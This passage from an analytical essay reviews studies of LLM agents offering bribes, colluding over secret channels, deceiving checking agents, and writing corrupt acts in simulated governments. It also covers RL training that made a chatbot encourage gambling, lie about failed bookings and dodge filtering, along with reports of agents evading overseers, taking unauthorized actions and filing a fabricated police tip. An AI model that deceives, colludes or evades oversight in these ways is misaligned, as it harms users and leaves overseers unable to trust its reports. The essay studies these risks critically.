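This matters for RL because offering a bribe to the wrong official in real life can have serious consequences. Suppose the reward is 1 for getting a permit and −1 for being reported to the police, and an ordinary application succeeds 20% of the time. If one official in ten takes bribes and the others all report them, an agent that bribes officials at random gets an average reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. RL would suppress bribery long before the agent learned whom to approach. To beat the ordinary application's average of 0.2, the agent would have to choose a willing official more than 60% of the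 time. In the game, a member loses nothing when a bribe fails, so RL has time to improve the strategy.

Other experiments also supply a channel, and they show that a model can be willing to collude without being good at it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models a secret advantage, such as a private line to one other player, and told them it was unfair. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Those that accepted then had to choose a partner. When the advantage was a set of secret hints, GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95%. Claude refused every invitation, so nearly all of these attempts failed.

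GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't sound anyone out before making an offer, and each offer was separate, so they couldn't learn from a refusal. Still, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to the problem of finding the right official, and both models were bad at it despite being fairly strong.

Once the private line was open, even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used it well. In a bluffing game, partners agreed not to challenge each other and told each other their cards. Their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32.

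The wording of the offer also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never accepted the private line when the offer called it unfair, and always accepted it when the description was neutral. The bribery game's instructions are also neutral, since they use the word "payments" and never "bribes", so Luna might have paid less often if they had called the payments bribes.

Making a corrupt deal is also easier than keeping it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had models elect a manager who could reward and punish the others. When the job carried a salary, five of the six models privately offered favours for votes. But of the deals the researchers could trace to the end, both sides honoured only 18%, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. Some of the broken deals may have been shrewd betrayals, but people would soon stop making deals if four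 in five failed. The rules also told candidates that they could send private deal messages, so the models didn't come up with the idea themselves.

The closest parallel to the permit is an experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where agents had to get a flawed proposal past another agent that checked it against written rules. The researchers told the agents to use persuasion, deception or threats, and every model tested turned some rejections into approvals. Deception worked best, while threats were harder to elicit and had less effect. Because the models succeeded when prompted, RL would have something to strengthen. But the agents could keep trying after a rejection, whereas the first decision was final in the comparison runs, so some of the improvement comes from having more chances. The checking agent also had no option of ignoring the messages.

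### A government full of familiar characters

In larger simulations, the models determine more of what happens. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) gave 21 to 28 agents roles in an imaginary government, such as the treasury, the parliament or the central bank. A separate model, called the Game Master, determined the outcome of each action. Another language model then judged the transcripts for corruption.

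The table shows the percentage of runs in which the judge found what the researchers call core corruption, which includes bribery, theft, extortion and favouritism. Severe cases are in brackets.

| Model | "Communist": central planning | "Socialist": elected government, mixed economy | "US federal": separate branches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 75 (50) | 30 (10) | 42 (17) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 (10) | 0 (0) | 60 (40) |
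| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 70 (60) | 50 (30) | 60 (50) |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 90 (70) | 80 (80) | 70 (70) |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 (80) | 80 (50) | 100 (100) |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the choice of model, except where nearly every run is corrupt. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-5 mini and Claude both did best under the "socialist" template, but they did worst under different ones. Each figure also rests on only 8 to 12 runs, so a single run moves it by about ten percentage points. (The templates are stylised and say nothing about real countries.)

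The table is even harder to read as a measure of skill. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, was corrupt at least as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 under every template, though it is unlikely to be better at conspiring. Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm weak constraints, citing the 4-billion-parameter Qwen. But GPT-5 mini and Claude were less corrupt than that model, despite being much more capable.

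A simpler explanation is that the judge's scores reflect how readily a model tells a familiar story. The scoring guide lists "Black market fuel syndicates bribe transport officers and divert shipments" as an example of corruption, but an honest minister could write that sentence in a warning to the cabinet. Even when an agent describes its own corrupt act, the Game Master, a language model trained on the same stories, decides whether the act succeeds.

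The counting method probably inflates the rates as well, because a single flagged passage makes the whole run count as corrupt. The judge read 28,112 passages, or about 156 per run if they were spread evenly over the table's 180 runs. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent passages, about 79% of clean runs would count as corrupt.

The researchers checked the judge against people on 200 passages. Most human readers agreed with 82% of its flags, and it missed about a quarter of the passages they considered corrupt. The judge therefore recognises roughly the same corruption as people do. But the readers, like the judge, were assessing whether a passage contained corruption, not whether the scheme would have worked. A test of competence would have to check whether the money was gone without an alert auditor noticing.

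The simulations are still relevant to RL because a model that so readily writes corrupt acts would try them during training, which is the first thing the ready-made view requires. They don't show how many of those attempts would succeed against someone trying to stop them.

### Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing its users

None of these experiments trained models on the strategy in question, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) did. It used RL to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn good ratings from simulated users. Some users wanted encouragement for a bad habit, such as gambling. Others wanted to book a flight or a table through a system that always failed, and only the chatbot could see the failure.

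Before training, the model showed almost no problematic behavior, apart from some bad advice about risky choices and a habit of agreeing with people's politics. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging addictions and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. The same happened with other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Manipulation could grow this quickly from almost nothing because small steps toward it earned higher ratings. Simulated users rated conversations from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per environment, reinforced the ten best-rated and discouraged the ten worst-rated. At first, the best ten only had to be slightly more approving than the rest, even if none contained manipulation, and the next round could build on them. The buyer of the cologne learned to lower its opening offer in much the same way. Bribery offers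 no such gradual path, because hinting at a bribe without fully offering one earns nothing and may alarm the official.

The starting model could presumably have written an encouraging message to a gambler if given a strong enough prompt, since its pretraining text must have contained many such messages. Safety training had made it unlikely to do so, and RL removed that effect. RL therefore seems to have changed the model's disposition more than it taught a new skill. How often a model uses a strategy before RL is also a poor guide to what will happen during RL, because a model that almost never uses it unprompted may start doing so routinely after only a few rounds of training.

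The best-known result comes from a version of the experiment in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the chatbot had notes describing each user's character. It learned to encourage the bad habits of the 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice.

In a variant of the experiment, half of the users were vulnerable, and the only visible difference was that they preferred red while the others preferred blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. It had evidently learned to use any cue that predicted a reward, whether or not the cue had anything to do with vulnerability. This suggests that its targeting of gullible users was also cruder than a skilled reading of vulnerable people.

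In a harder variant, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. After training, 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. This is decent evidence that RL can teach a model to react to what someone reveals. However, an agent offering bribes would soon get into trouble if it misjudged a fifth of honest officials.

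Training also produced behavior that got around supervision. When the researchers removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk customers out of making them. This adjustment happened over many rounds of training, but an agent dealing with one official has to adjust between one email and the next.

Most of these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs with up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that RL can teach a model to earn a user's trust early in a conversation and exploit it later. Because the users were simulated, the results also may not fully apply to people. However, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led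 models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

Later work found similar effects. Vedanta and Kumaraguru cite *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), in which models competing for audiences used deception that improved their results. The negotiators in the previous section also became less honest when RL rewarded a better price. RL seems to strengthen deception easily when the deception is rewarded within a single conversation.

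### Finding a channel

A corrupt scheme usually has to last beyond a single conversation and withstand questions from outsiders. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes small exploratory tests with GPT-6 Luna agents that had learned to approve a partner's work without the complete log that the rules required. They approved it in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for new agents. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, every agent told the truth, even though a one-word lie would have protected its partner. After the channel was closed, the colluding agents approved only 4 of 60, about the same as before the collusion began.

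Lying to the auditor would have taken no skill, so this limit came from the agents' disposition, and RL might well remove it. Their dependence on the channel is more informative, because they didn't find another way to continue.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that agents can communicate covertly over an open channel, without a dedicated secret one, at least with other AI agents that may be inclined to cooperate. Baltaji and Varshney cite *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), in which agents colluded in public channels and the agents overseeing them failed to flag it. They also cite *Covert Assistance* (Alnuhait and colleagues, 2026), in which agents with no hostile aim communicated covertly and evaded oversight while helping users.

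There are also signs that agents will approach people uninvited. In *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that some agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorized actions and even tried to trick a person into running harmful software. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), a bdnews24.com report citing the BBC, describes an agent that gave false information to a real institution.

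These incidents are strong evidence that agents can deceive outside games built for the purpose. However, police forces invite tips from the public, so an agent can send one without an officer's trust or silence. Tricking someone into running a program only has to work until the program runs. A bribed official, by contrast, knows what happened and can talk about it later.

The bribery game also doesn't test behavior over a realistic period. It lasts 15 rounds, and a written history reminds each player of its own past payments and fines. The covert chatbot in the eight-week persuasion experiment did operate over a realistic period, but it barely changed anyone's mind.

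No study has yet shown an agent finding the right official, building his trust and keeping a scheme going without being given a channel for it. To get the permit, the agent would have to discover which of a dozen officials decides, and learn, without asking him outright, whether he takes bribes. It would then need a way to pay him that his colleagues wouldn't notice, and an innocent explanation ready if they did. When the company applied for its next permit, the agent would need him to be still willing, or would have to start again with his successor if he had been replaced.
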